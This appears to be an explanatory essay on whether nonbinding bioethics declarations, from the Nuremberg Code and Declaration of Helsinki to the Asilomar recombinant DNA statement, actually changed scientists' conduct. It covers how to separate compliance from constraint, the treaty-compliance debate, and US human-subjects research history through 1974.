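# Did nonbinding bioethics declarations change what scientists did in the laboratory?

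## What nonbinding declarations are and how to tell whether they change anything

Bioethics declarations are written statements about what researchers may do to human beings, human embryos and human genes. Courts, medical associations, United Nations bodies and groups of scientists have issued them since 1947, on subjects from experiments on prisoners to cloning and the editing of inherited DNA. Almost none are legally binding on researchers. A scientist who ignores one may lose a grant, a publication or colleagues' respect, but no prosecutor can bring a case based on the declaration alone.

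In 2018, a researcher in China announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and people began to ask publicly whether nonbinding declarations change what scientists do. The same question applies to the safety promises that AI companies now make. It is hard to answer because many of the people who follow a declaration would have behaved the same way without it.

### Soft law and hard law

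Soft law consists of written norms, such as declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct, that are presented as authoritative but that no court will enforce. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties whose breach carries legal penalties. Isasi, in *Human Gene Editing*, makes much the same distinction but adds that hard and soft law often reinforce or complete each other.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a sharp line separates binding from nonbinding texts. Strict positivists hold that law binds by definition, so to them "soft law" is close to a contradiction in terms. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a continuum, and they borrow three measures of hardness from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: whether the text creates a legal obligation, how precise it is, and whether it authorizes a third party, such as a court, to interpret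 it. On this view, a ratified treaty can be rather soft if its wording leaves governments free to do as they like. The continuum is useful to diplomats deciding what to sign, but Shaffer and Pollack concede that a judge still has to decide whether a text binds, and a scientist wondering about the risk of prison faces roughly the same question.

In practice, countries combine hard and soft law. By Isasi's count, more than forty countries regulate human gene editing through a mix of statutes, professional guidelines, funding policies and international declarations. A guideline can also become binding without being reworded. Once a funder writes it into grant contracts, a breach of the guideline becomes a breach of contract. Some soft law also becomes binding over time. *The Governance of Human (Germline) Genome Modification* (Romano, Boggio and Almqvist, 2019) gives the best-known example,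 the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 as a list of aspirations, and governments then invoked it and copied it into their constitutions until it became customary international law, meaning practice that states follow out of a sense of legal duty.

### The instruments and their addressees

The texts that matter most for laboratory and clinical research differ a good deal in who issued them and whom they address.

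| Instrument | Date | Issued by | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code | 1947 | American judges at the trial of Nazi doctors | Anyone who experiments on people |
| Declaration of Helsinki | 1964, latest revision 2024 | World Medical Association | Doctors; since 2024, everyone involved in medical research |
| Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) | 1975 | Organisers of a scientific conference in California | Molecular biologists |
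| Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights | 1997 | UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency | Mainly states |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | 2005 | UN General Assembly | States |
| International Summit statement on human gene editing | 2015 | Organising committee of a summit that American, British and Chinese academies hosted | Scientists and clinicians |
| Guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research | 2006, with later revisions | The society, a professional body | Scientists and clinicians, along with their funders, journals and reviewers |

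The addressee of a declaration matters because it determines how many steps separate the text from laboratory work. In the cloning declaration, the General Assembly called on states to prohibit certain uses of genetic engineering. A biologist working with embryos has no instruction to follow from that call until a legislature or ministry acts on it, and many never do. The Asilomar organisers, by contrast, were writing for people who would be back in their own laboratories within days.

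Revisions can also change whom a declaration is addressed to. A side-by-side comparison by DGHO, the German society for blood and cancer medicine, shows that the earlier Helsinki text was addressed primarily to physicians and only encouraged others to adopt its principles. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) extends the principles to all individuals, teams and organisations in medical research. The text now covers the many people who run studies without a medical degree, but the association gained no new power over them.

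### Compliance without constraint

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason. Constraint is the part of compliance that the rule caused, meaning what people refrained from or added to their routine because the rule existed. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, makes nearly the same distinction, using the term "effectiveness" rather than "constraint", and argues that a high rate of compliance can even indicate that a rule has very little effect.

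People may comply with a rule because they never wanted to do what it forbids. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at about the number of whales that whalers wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect (though it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures), but the quotas saved hardly any whales.

States or scientists may comply with a declaration because they are unable to do what it prohibits. When the Soviet economy collapsed, output and pollution fell together, and the successor states fully met many of their environmental treaties without making any effort. UNESCO's members adopted the genome declaration in 1997, some fifteen years before the gene-editing tool CRISPR gave ordinary laboratories a practical way to alter an embryo's DNA at a chosen point. The absence of edited babies in those years is therefore almost no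 evidence that the declaration changed what scientists did.

A statute may also stop them. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, one of the laws that Isasi surveys, bans artificially altering human germline cells and using the altered cells for fertilisation. A German laboratory that has never started a pregnancy with an edited embryo is complying with both the 2015 summit statement and this criminal statute, which is twenty-five years older. The statute seems enough to explain the laboratory's restraint on its own.

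A rule can also change behavior even when people often break it. Most drivers on American freeways exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles failed to meet federal air standards for decades, but the number of days its ozone exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala acknowledges that other causes may have contributed, but few people would conclude from the violations that the Clean Air Act had failed. Likewise, counting breaches of the Declaration of Helsinki cannot by itself show whether the declaration had any effect.

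All of this amounts to a subtraction. Let r₀ be the share of capable researchers who would commit the forbidden act if the text did not exist, and r₁ the share who commit it with the text in place. Then:

constraint = r₀ − r₁

Where a text asks researchers to add something, such as obtaining consent, the order of the terms reverses. Compliance is 1 − r₁, which does not include r₀. We can only estimate r₀, because it describes what would have happened had the text never appeared. The result can also be zero or negative. If a statement lists the conditions under which an act would be acceptable, someone who believes he has met them may take it as permission.

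Occasionally a government removes a rule, which makes it possible to observe something close to r₀. In the 1990s Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Most residents went on driving much as before. The share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months, and most of these fast drivers came from other states. The old limit had therefore been keeping perhaps three drivers in a hundred below that speed, while informal habit restrained most of the rest. Because speed limits carry fines, Montana is not evidence that an unenforced rule restrains anybody. But it suggests that if declarations on cloning or embryo editing have an effect, it is probably on a few people at the edge of the profession, since most scientists would hold back without them.

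### The dispute over treaties

For thirty years, political scientists have argued about this subtraction in the case of treaties. In the early 1990s, some scholars reported that states generally keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this finding but not the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

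States can choose treaties that they will find easy to keep, so Downs and colleagues propose judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two states that begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each side knows that cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need heavier penalties, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. This suggests that texts with no penalty are unlikely to sustain large changes, but the model assumes that parties cheat whenever it benefits them, which may not be true of a scientist with scruples.

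The clearest test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Members who accept it agree not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for non-signatories. This 50-point gap is consistent with the treaty having a large effect.

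But the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signature, and IMF officials routinely urged countries to sign once they had liberalised. Von Stein compares the naive method to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. She instead modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, so that unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to open markets, could influence both. She concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

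Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate of the treaty's effect had been as high as 27 percentage points, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005). They argued that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If signing is burdensome, the governments that sign should mostly be willing ones, but even they face bad years when they are tempted to renege. Early reform does not count against the treaty either, because a government that plans to sign has reason to reform beforehand. They also traced much of the difference between the two estimates to other modelling choices, especially how the models handled time.

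Simmons and Hopkins paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar restrictions and similar economic and political measures over the preceding four years. They estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. Pairing removes only measured differences, so part of von Stein's objection still stands. The interval also includes both Simmons's estimate of 27 points and the 13 that Simmons and Hopkins attribute to von Stein. The central estimates of the reduction are all above zero but far below the raw gap of fifty points.

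The selection problem is worse for bioethics declarations. Laboratories don't sign the UN cloning declaration, so signatories can't be compared with non-signatories. Selection happens earlier, when drafters settle on wording that most of the people in the room can already accept. The case for constraint is also weaker, because it depends on governments making political sacrifices to ratify and staking their reputations on compliance. A scientist whose professional society issues a guideline has sacrificed nothing and may not have read it. Texts that the researchers concerned negotiate among themselves, as at Asilomar, fall between treaties and such guidelines.

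### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 laboratories are capable of some forbidden procedure. Without a declaration two would attempt it, and with the declaration one does. Compliance is 99.5%, but it would have been 99% with no declaration at all. Constraint is the difference, half a percentage point. That small difference represents half of all the attempts, which matters a great deal if the prevented attempt would have produced a child.

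The compliance figure is also easy to inflate. Counting the single attempt against 10,000 biology laboratories, most of which could not perform the procedure, raises compliance to 99.99% without any change in what laboratories did.

Suppose an observer knows only how many attempts took place and wants to judge whether the declaration worked. Suppose also that each of the 200 laboratories has an independent 1% chance of making an attempt if the declaration has no effect, and a 0.5% chance if it halves the risk.

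| Attempts observed | Probability if the declaration does nothing | Probability if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 37% |
| 1 | 27% | 37% |
| 2 | 27% | 18% |

An observer who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should put the chance that the declaration worked at 73% if there are no violations, 58% if there is one, and 40% if there are two. One violation raises the estimate above 50% because, if the declaration were useless, we would expect two on average, though newspapers would surely report the one as proof of failure. None of these results is close to conclusive.

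Even this overstates the evidence, because it assumes we know how many attempts to expect without the declaration. If almost nobody wanted to try, and the expected number were only 0.1, the chance of seeing no attempts would be 90% with a useless declaration and 95% with one that halved the risk, so an observer would learn almost nothing from the absence of attempts.

### Evidence that helps

Evidence is useful here only if it helps estimate r₀. Comparing counts from before and after a text is introduced can do this for common acts, but it helps little with acts as rare as a cloning attempt. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examines global cigarette consumption using an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend shifts when a treaty is introduced, and a forecast of what consumption would have been without the treaty. The study also separates the question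 of whether tobacco policies work from the question of whether the treaty was an effective way to bring them about. Ethics review might likewise protect patients well even if the Declaration of Helsinki played no part in creating it.

Another approach is to compare how researchers follow the same rule with and without a gatekeeper, such as a funder, journal or ethics committee whose money, publication or approval they need. If conduct improves only where a gatekeeper demands proof of compliance, the declaration alone probably had little effect, though it may have supplied the rule that the gatekeeper adopted.

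Near-violations are the closest thing to direct evidence of r₀. A researcher who had the skill and a plan, but then stopped or was refused, corresponds to one of the two researchers in the invented example. Such people seldom come forward, so the known cases must be an undercount, by an unknown amount.

Testimony is easier to collect but less reliable. The World Health Organization has a nonbinding code on recruiting health workers from abroad, and *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews about its influence in four high-income countries. Eleven months after adoption, and again after four years, most informants said that the code had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation. Their answers are fairly persuasive evidence about direct effects, but less so about slow changes in what officials take for granted, which they might not trace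 to any text. Scientists are also tempted to credit their own restraint to principle. Documents from the time, such as protocols, grant conditions and letters of refusal, are a useful check because the people who wrote them did not yet know what would happen.

The evidence to look for depends on how a declaration influences laboratory work. A researcher may read it and decide, as a matter of conscience, not to do something profitable or interesting, and diaries and later recollections may be the only evidence. Researchers across a field may agree to stop at once, which leaves a gap in the field's publications. Funders can make compliance a condition of their grants, and the grant terms will record it. Journals can refuse papers that violate the declaration, which leaves dated submissions and registry entries that anyone can count. Legislators can copy it into a statute. The penalties then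 come from the statute, and how much credit the declaration deserves depends on whether legislators would have passed the same law without it.

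## Ethics codes without enforcement: human subjects research, 1947 to 1974

The simplest way for a declaration to change laboratory practice is for researchers to read it and follow it. American medicine after the Second World War is a good test of whether this happens, because doctors who experimented on people had a famous code to follow and, until the 1960s, almost nobody to enforce it.

### What the codes required

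In August 1947, three American judges in Nuremberg finished trying twenty-three Nazi doctors and officials. Their judgment included ten principles for experiments on human beings, now called *The Nuremberg Code* (Nuremberg Military Tribunals, 1947). The first principle begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Subjects must be legally able to consent, free from force and deceit, and informed enough about the purpose, methods and hazards to make a real decision. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment is personally responsible for making sure the consent is valid. The judges made no exception for children, who cannot legally consent, or for patients whom an experimental treatment might help.

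*Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997) traces much of the Code's wording to Andrew Ivy, an American medical researcher whom the American Medical Association sent to the trial as an expert witness. The association's delegates had approved a shorter version of Ivy's rules in December 1946, and its journal printed them among other items of business. The judges added that scientists already widely understood these principles. If so, the Code required nothing new of American researchers, and their compliance would be little evidence of its influence.

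Ivy told the court that Germany's interior ministry had issued its own rules in 1931. They were more detailed than the Nuremberg Code and called for consent both in experimental treatment and in research that could not help the patient. They did not protect the prisoners in the camps, though it is unfair to judge any guideline by whether it restrained a dictatorship bent on murder.

The World Medical Association spent the decade from 1954 discussing a code that doctors would write for themselves, and it adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The declaration distinguished research that might also treat the patient from research done purely for knowledge. It kept the requirement of consent for purely scientific research, but let a guardian consent for someone who was legally unable to. In research that might treat the patient, a doctor should obtain consent if possible and if it was consistent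 with "patient psychology", which left much to the doctor's judgment. The association did not add a requirement for a committee to review experiments in advance until 1975.

### Healthy volunteers and sick patients

The Nuremberg judges were roughly right about research on healthy people. American researchers could point to a custom of asking volunteers for consent that went back at least to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments around 1900. But doctors who did research on the sick worked within a tradition of trust in the physician's wisdom, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments explains in its *ACHRE Report*. President Clinton appointed the committee in 1994 to investigate three decades of government-sponsored radiation research and gave it access to secret files.

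The committee also interviewed eminent physicians who had done research in the 1940s and 1950s. It concluded in its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) that doctors of the period commonly used patients as research subjects without their awareness or consent. It found little evidence of consent rules or practices except in research with healthy subjects. The word "commonly" does not rest on a count. The committee could find only fragments of information on the great majority of the nearly 4,000 radiation experiments it identified, and the interviews recorded memories some forty years old.

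Consent practices changed little after the Nuremberg Code, so there was little change for it to have caused. Researchers asked healthy volunteers for consent both before and after the Code, and they generally did not ask patients in either period.

Ivy himself probably wanted consent from all subjects. Herman Wigodsky, who had worked under him, told the committee that Ivy made no distinction between sick and healthy subjects. But Wigodsky also described Ivy's rules as "pretty much an expression of his personal philosophy about research". In *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, a part of its report, the committee doubts that the medical association's delegates would have approved the rules if Ivy had said explicitly that they covered patients. The association did not specifically endorse informed consent in ordinary treatment until 1981.

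Many American doctors thought the Code did not apply to them. The psychiatrist and legal scholar Jay Katz summed up their view as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". Moreno lists several reasons: doctors regarded the Nazi crimes as too extreme to bear on civilised research, thought the Hippocratic tradition was enough for the profession to police itself, and saw that an absolute consent rule would end long-standing research on children. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), a reappraisal in the American Medical Association's journal, argues that these doctors misread the judgment, because the judges had meant their principles to cover ordinary research in medical institutions too.

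One exception was a metabolic research ward that the sociologist Renée Fox studied in the early 1950s. Its doctors worried a good deal about what they were doing to patients, and Fox paraphrased the Nuremberg Code as the principle they worked by. This is about the best evidence that conscience could lead doctors to apply the Code. But it concerns only one ward, and doctors who worried that much may well have behaved decently without the Code.

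### What researchers did

The closest thing to a census is a 1962 survey, fifteen years after the Nuremberg Code, in which a research institute at Boston University asked 86 university departments of medicine how they handled human experiments. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, reports that 52 departments replied. Nine had a document setting out procedures, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments, or 31% of those replying, used special consent forms for research. The departments that did not reply were probably no more likely to have such documents or forms, so the true shares may have been even lower.

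In March 1965, Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, described a number of troubling experiments at a conference, and several newspapers reported on them. The American Medical Association's journal rejected his longer written account, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a revised version with 22 examples in June 1966. The examples came from the work of reputable researchers at leading institutions, and Beecher left out the names. In some, doctors withheld effective treatment from people with rheumatic fever and typhoid, according to Harvard Magazine.

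Beecher chose his 22 examples because they were bad, so they cannot show how common such research was. He made one attempt to estimate a rate, reading 100 consecutive human studies published in 1964 and judging that 12 of them seemed unethical, according to Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside*. If the hundred were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 20%, but they were not quite random, and Beecher alone judged them, from the printed papers. There is also no matching sample from before 1947, so the figure cannot show whether the Code had reduced such work. The 22 examples do establish that the researchers felt they had little to hide, since they described the experiments in print, and editors and referees let them through.

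Two of the 22 became notorious. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, arranged for patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to be injected with live cancer cells. The doctors told the patients that the procedure was experimental but did not mention cancer. New York's licensing authorities found Southam and the hospital's director of medicine guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put both on probation for a year. Southam's colleagues later elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research.

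At Willowbrook, a New York State institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis from the 1950s onwards. The parents had consented, but some had found that they could not get a child admitted unless they agreed to the research. Their consent fell well short of the free choice that the Nuremberg judges had in mind.

British researchers ran similar experiments. Maurice Pappworth, a London physician, collected examples from medical journals and published them in 1967 as *Human Guinea Pigs*, naming the researchers. Britain's Medical Research Council had stated in 1964 that research of no direct benefit to the subject required true consent. Many of Pappworth's cases predated that statement, so they are not evidence that it failed, but they came after the Nuremberg Code.

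The Tuskegee study continued for twenty-five years after the Nuremberg Code and eight years after the Declaration of Helsinki. From 1932, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Alabama, some 400 of them with syphilis, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They deceived the men about their condition and kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, a junior employee of the service, objected in writing in 1966 and again in 1968. A panel of doctors considered the matter in 1969 and let the study continue, so the inaction cannot be explained by a lack of ethical objections. The study ended in 1972, within months of a newspaper report based on documents that Buxtun had leaked.

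### Orders inside the government

Parts of the US government adopted consent rules early, and in private. This suggests that the codes did not fail only because they came from outsiders with no authority over American researchers.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had inherited a wartime project in which doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium. In April 1947 its general manager wrote that future research on patients would require two doctors to certify in writing that each patient had understood the treatment and agreed to it. A letter that November required the patient's own "complete and informed consent in writing". Yet in 1951 an information officer at Los Alamos, the commission's weapons laboratory, had only a vague idea of the policy and had to ask what it was. Moreno infers that hardly anyone had circulated the letters.

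The second letter had gone to Robert Stone, a radiologist. Three years later Stone, advising on a nuclear-powered aircraft, argued that only human experiments could show how much radiation its crew could stand. When officials discussed using prisoners who volunteered, Shields Warren, the commission's head of biology and medicine, objected that they had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". Here the trial did have some effect on an administrator in a closed meeting.

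The Defense Department went further and adopted the Nuremberg principles as policy. After two years of argument, a department lawyer named Stephen Jackson advised in October 1952 that it should adopt them whole, because they "already had international juridical sanction". He added a ban on using prisoners of war, and Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary of defense, added a requirement that consent be in writing. Charles Wilson, the new secretary of defense, signed the policy on 26 February 1953. It covered research on defence against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The text reprinted by the National Academies required written approval for each experiment from the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force. The officials who received the memorandum were responsible for their services' compliance.

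Wilson's memorandum had as much formal authority as a rule could have in a military organisation, but it was top secret. The department did not declassify it until August 1975, a year after Congress had legislated on human research. Many of the people whose conduct Wilson wanted to control were university doctors on military contracts, who could not comply with the memorandum because they had no clearance to read it. The order did reach some important people. A letter of March 1953 between the two senior officers of the Armed Forces Epidemiological Board refers to the lawyer's reasoning. The board oversaw military research on infectious disease and later sponsored the Willowbrook experiments.

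The Army eventually wrote the Nuremberg principles into its medical research contracts, which should have made them binding. Administrators at Harvard Medical School noticed the clause in 1961, and an assistant dean, Joseph Gardella, objected that the Code had been a response to Nazi atrocities and did not necessarily suit American research. Beecher offered to draft a replacement. His version relied less on consent than on the relationship between doctor and patient, and the Army soon let Harvard use it instead. Beecher, who later exposed the 22 experiments, had thus helped remove the Nuremberg Code from his own university's contracts. Notes to the radiation committee's report, published by the Department of Energy, record that he criticised the Code for its "naive assumption" that consent was easy to get.

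Wilson's order thus lacked most of what makes an order effective. Researchers did not know about it, doctors who did tended to think it irrelevant to patients, and when a powerful university objected, the Army changed the rule rather than lose the research.

In the same years, the Atomic Energy Commission had a near monopoly on the supply of radioactive isotopes, and it distributed them for human research through a system that worked with "human use" committees at hospitals and universities. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the government and its researchers had substantial success in limiting physical risk, particularly in isotope work, but it found little sign of a similar effort to obtain patients' consent. Experiments that exposed a patient's whole body to an external beam needed no isotope shipment, and in the early years the government did not require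 prior review of their risks. This is what one would expect if the commission's control of a scarce material made researchers more careful. But researchers also feared radiation in a way they did not fear missing consent, so some of the caution was probably their own.

### The 1966 funding rule and the 1974 Act

The change came from the Public Health Service, which was also running the Tuskegee study. Through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it had become the main federal funder of medical research. A 1953 policy at the NIH's own hospital required a committee to review every project with healthy volunteers, but the committee reviewed projects with patients only if someone referred them. James Shannon, the NIH director, later found that patients were undergoing nonstandard procedures without the scrutiny those procedures would have received in healthy volunteers. The NIH had no such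 policy for the universities it funded.

Shannon's worries grew after a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone. The Brooklyn cancer case added a legal worry because the Public Health Service had partly funded it. At a meeting of the service's advisory council in September 1965, one participant said that if the case went to court, "we would look pretty bad" for having no procedure. A related lawsuit did follow, and the service refused the hospital's request to take over its defence. The council passed a resolution in December, and the surgeon general, William Stewart, made it policy on 8 February 1966.

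A university that wanted a grant for research on people now had to explain how a committee of the researcher's colleagues would review the project first. The committee had to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining consent, and the balance of risks and benefits. That July, a revision set out in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) extended the rule to all the service's grants. Reviewers could have no stake in the project, and universities had to keep records of the reviewers' decisions and documentary evidence of informed consent. From 1 November 1966, the service would not consider an application for human research unless it had approved the institution's arrangements for review.

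The first version of the rule came four months before Beecher's article of June 1966, so the article cannot have prompted it. Historians nonetheless often begin the story with the article, and Rothman writes that change "began with a whistle-blower and a scandal" that month. Beecher's earlier book and his conference talk may have helped lead to the rule, and the article surely made it harder to resist.

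No one repeated the 1962 survey, but funding figures give a fair idea of how common review procedures had become a few years later. Frankel reports that NIH awarded more than 11,000 research grants in 1970 and that slightly over 30% involved human subjects. Each of those roughly 3,300 projects needed an institution with an approved review system. In 1962, only two of 52 departments had been able to produce guidelines that covered clinical research generally. Shannon recalled little opposition. Mordecai Gordon, an official in the NIH grants division, remembered objections from behavioural scientists, some of whose studies depended on deceiving the subjects, and from researchers who disliked the paperwork. The service had let each institution choose its own ethical principles, which gave a university like Harvard less to object to than the Army's clause had.

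A committee can approve everything it reviews, and Frankel did not try to measure how well the committees worked. Similarly, a signed consent form does not show that the patient understood the research. When the radiation committee reviewed research documents and interviewed nearly 1,900 patients in the mid-1990s, it found significant advances since the 1950s, but also misleading forms and seriously ill patients with unrealistic hopes of benefit. The funding rule quickly changed procedure almost everywhere that federal health grants went, but its effect on what patients understood was slower and less complete.

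The 1966 policy applied only to grants, so it did not cover Tuskegee, which was the Public Health Service's own study. After Tuskegee was exposed in 1972, Congress held hearings and, in July 1974, passed the National Research Act. The Act made review boards a legal condition of Public Health Service grants for research on people and set up a national commission to recommend further rules. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (DHEW), the service's parent department, had issued its own binding regulations that May. Even then, coverage was partial. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978) addressed its proposals to the department for research the department funded, conducted or regulated, but had to address them to Congress for all other research.

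### Did the codes work slowly?

Moreno argues against looking for an immediate effect. In this view, the principle of consent was hard to ignore once the Nuremberg judges had stated it, and people gradually saw that it applied to prisoners, then to all healthy subjects, then to patients whom an experiment could not help, and finally to patients whom it might. Meanwhile, the codes gave critics and officials something to cite, as in the lawyer's advice in the Pentagon and Warren's remark about the German trials. DHEW later attached a list of ethics codes to its policy guide for universities.

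This is partly right, but the history of the 1966 rule supports it less than one might expect. NIH officials considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, in the late 1950s, but gave up because they could not see how one code could cover all of medical research. An internal NIH report of November 1964 said that no generally accepted professional code for clinical research existed, although the World Medical Association had adopted the Declaration of Helsinki five months earlier. Shannon told the advisory council in 1965 that the existing codes suited particular circumstances and did not apply generally. The documents show that officials were worried about new surgery, lawsuits and Congress, and that they set the codes aside.

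Consent also had other sources. In 1767 an English court ruled against a surgeon who had tried a new procedure without the patient's consent, and in 1935 a Michigan court accepted experiments only if the patient knew about them and agreed. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required consent for tests of experimental drugs. This body of law could easily have led to a funding rule that mentioned consent even if the Nuremberg judges had written only their verdicts. The Code may have brought the rule about sooner or sharpened its wording, but it is impossible to tell from these documents by how much.

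Committee review, the part of the reform that changed what universities did, did not come from the text of either code. The Nuremberg principles do not mention it, and when the World Medical Association added it to the Declaration of Helsinki in 1975, American universities had already been doing it for nine years as a condition of receiving grants.

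## Pauses agreed among scientists: recombinant DNA and bird flu

The Nuremberg Code came from outside the medical profession, and most American doctors thought it did not apply to them. In 1974, by contrast, a group of molecular biologists asked their own colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did. This is the best-known case of a nonbinding text stopping laboratory work. Within months, however, the main funder of the research had adopted its own rules, so much of the compliance that people credit to the scientists' agreement took place when researchers also risked losing grants.

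### The Berg letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course on Long Island that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment, as the former NIH director Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

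Two years later the technique had become much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids about an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different organisms would stick together. Two scientists there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In a letter that *Science* published that September, Singer and Söll warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, but they did not ask anyone to stop work.

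The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, remarking that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in a letter with eleven signatories, among them Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

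- **Type 1** was the construction of new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give a bacterial strain antibiotic resistance or toxin genes it did not already have. It included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless those combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to self-copying DNA such as a plasmid or another virus.

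The signatories were less strict about joining other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, asking colleagues to weigh such experiments carefully and not to undertake them "lightly". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The deferral was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some outstanding questions. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

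A laboratory could go on cloning fruit fly or frog genes while complying with the letter, though people often remember it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, took offence partly because *Nature* had dropped a word when it printed the letter, making the letter look like a ban on research he had done for years.

### Asilomar and the NIH rules

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, roughly 60 came from outside the United States, and 16 were journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

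They nearly failed to agree. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Other scientists feared that people from neighbouring specialties would impose harsh rules on their work. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor would regulate their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and it passed shortly after noon the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

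The agreement replaced the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), described four levels of precautions, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers on leaving and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. Scientists were still to hold off on some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The organisers expected to revise all these recommendations as evidence came in.

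Within about a day of the vote, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The lead scientist had to supervise safety and report problems in writing. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out.

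| Period | Text in effect | Who could penalise a breach | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Berg letter | Nobody | None |
| February 1975 to June 1976 | Asilomar statement, as interim NIH rules | NIH, as funder | None |
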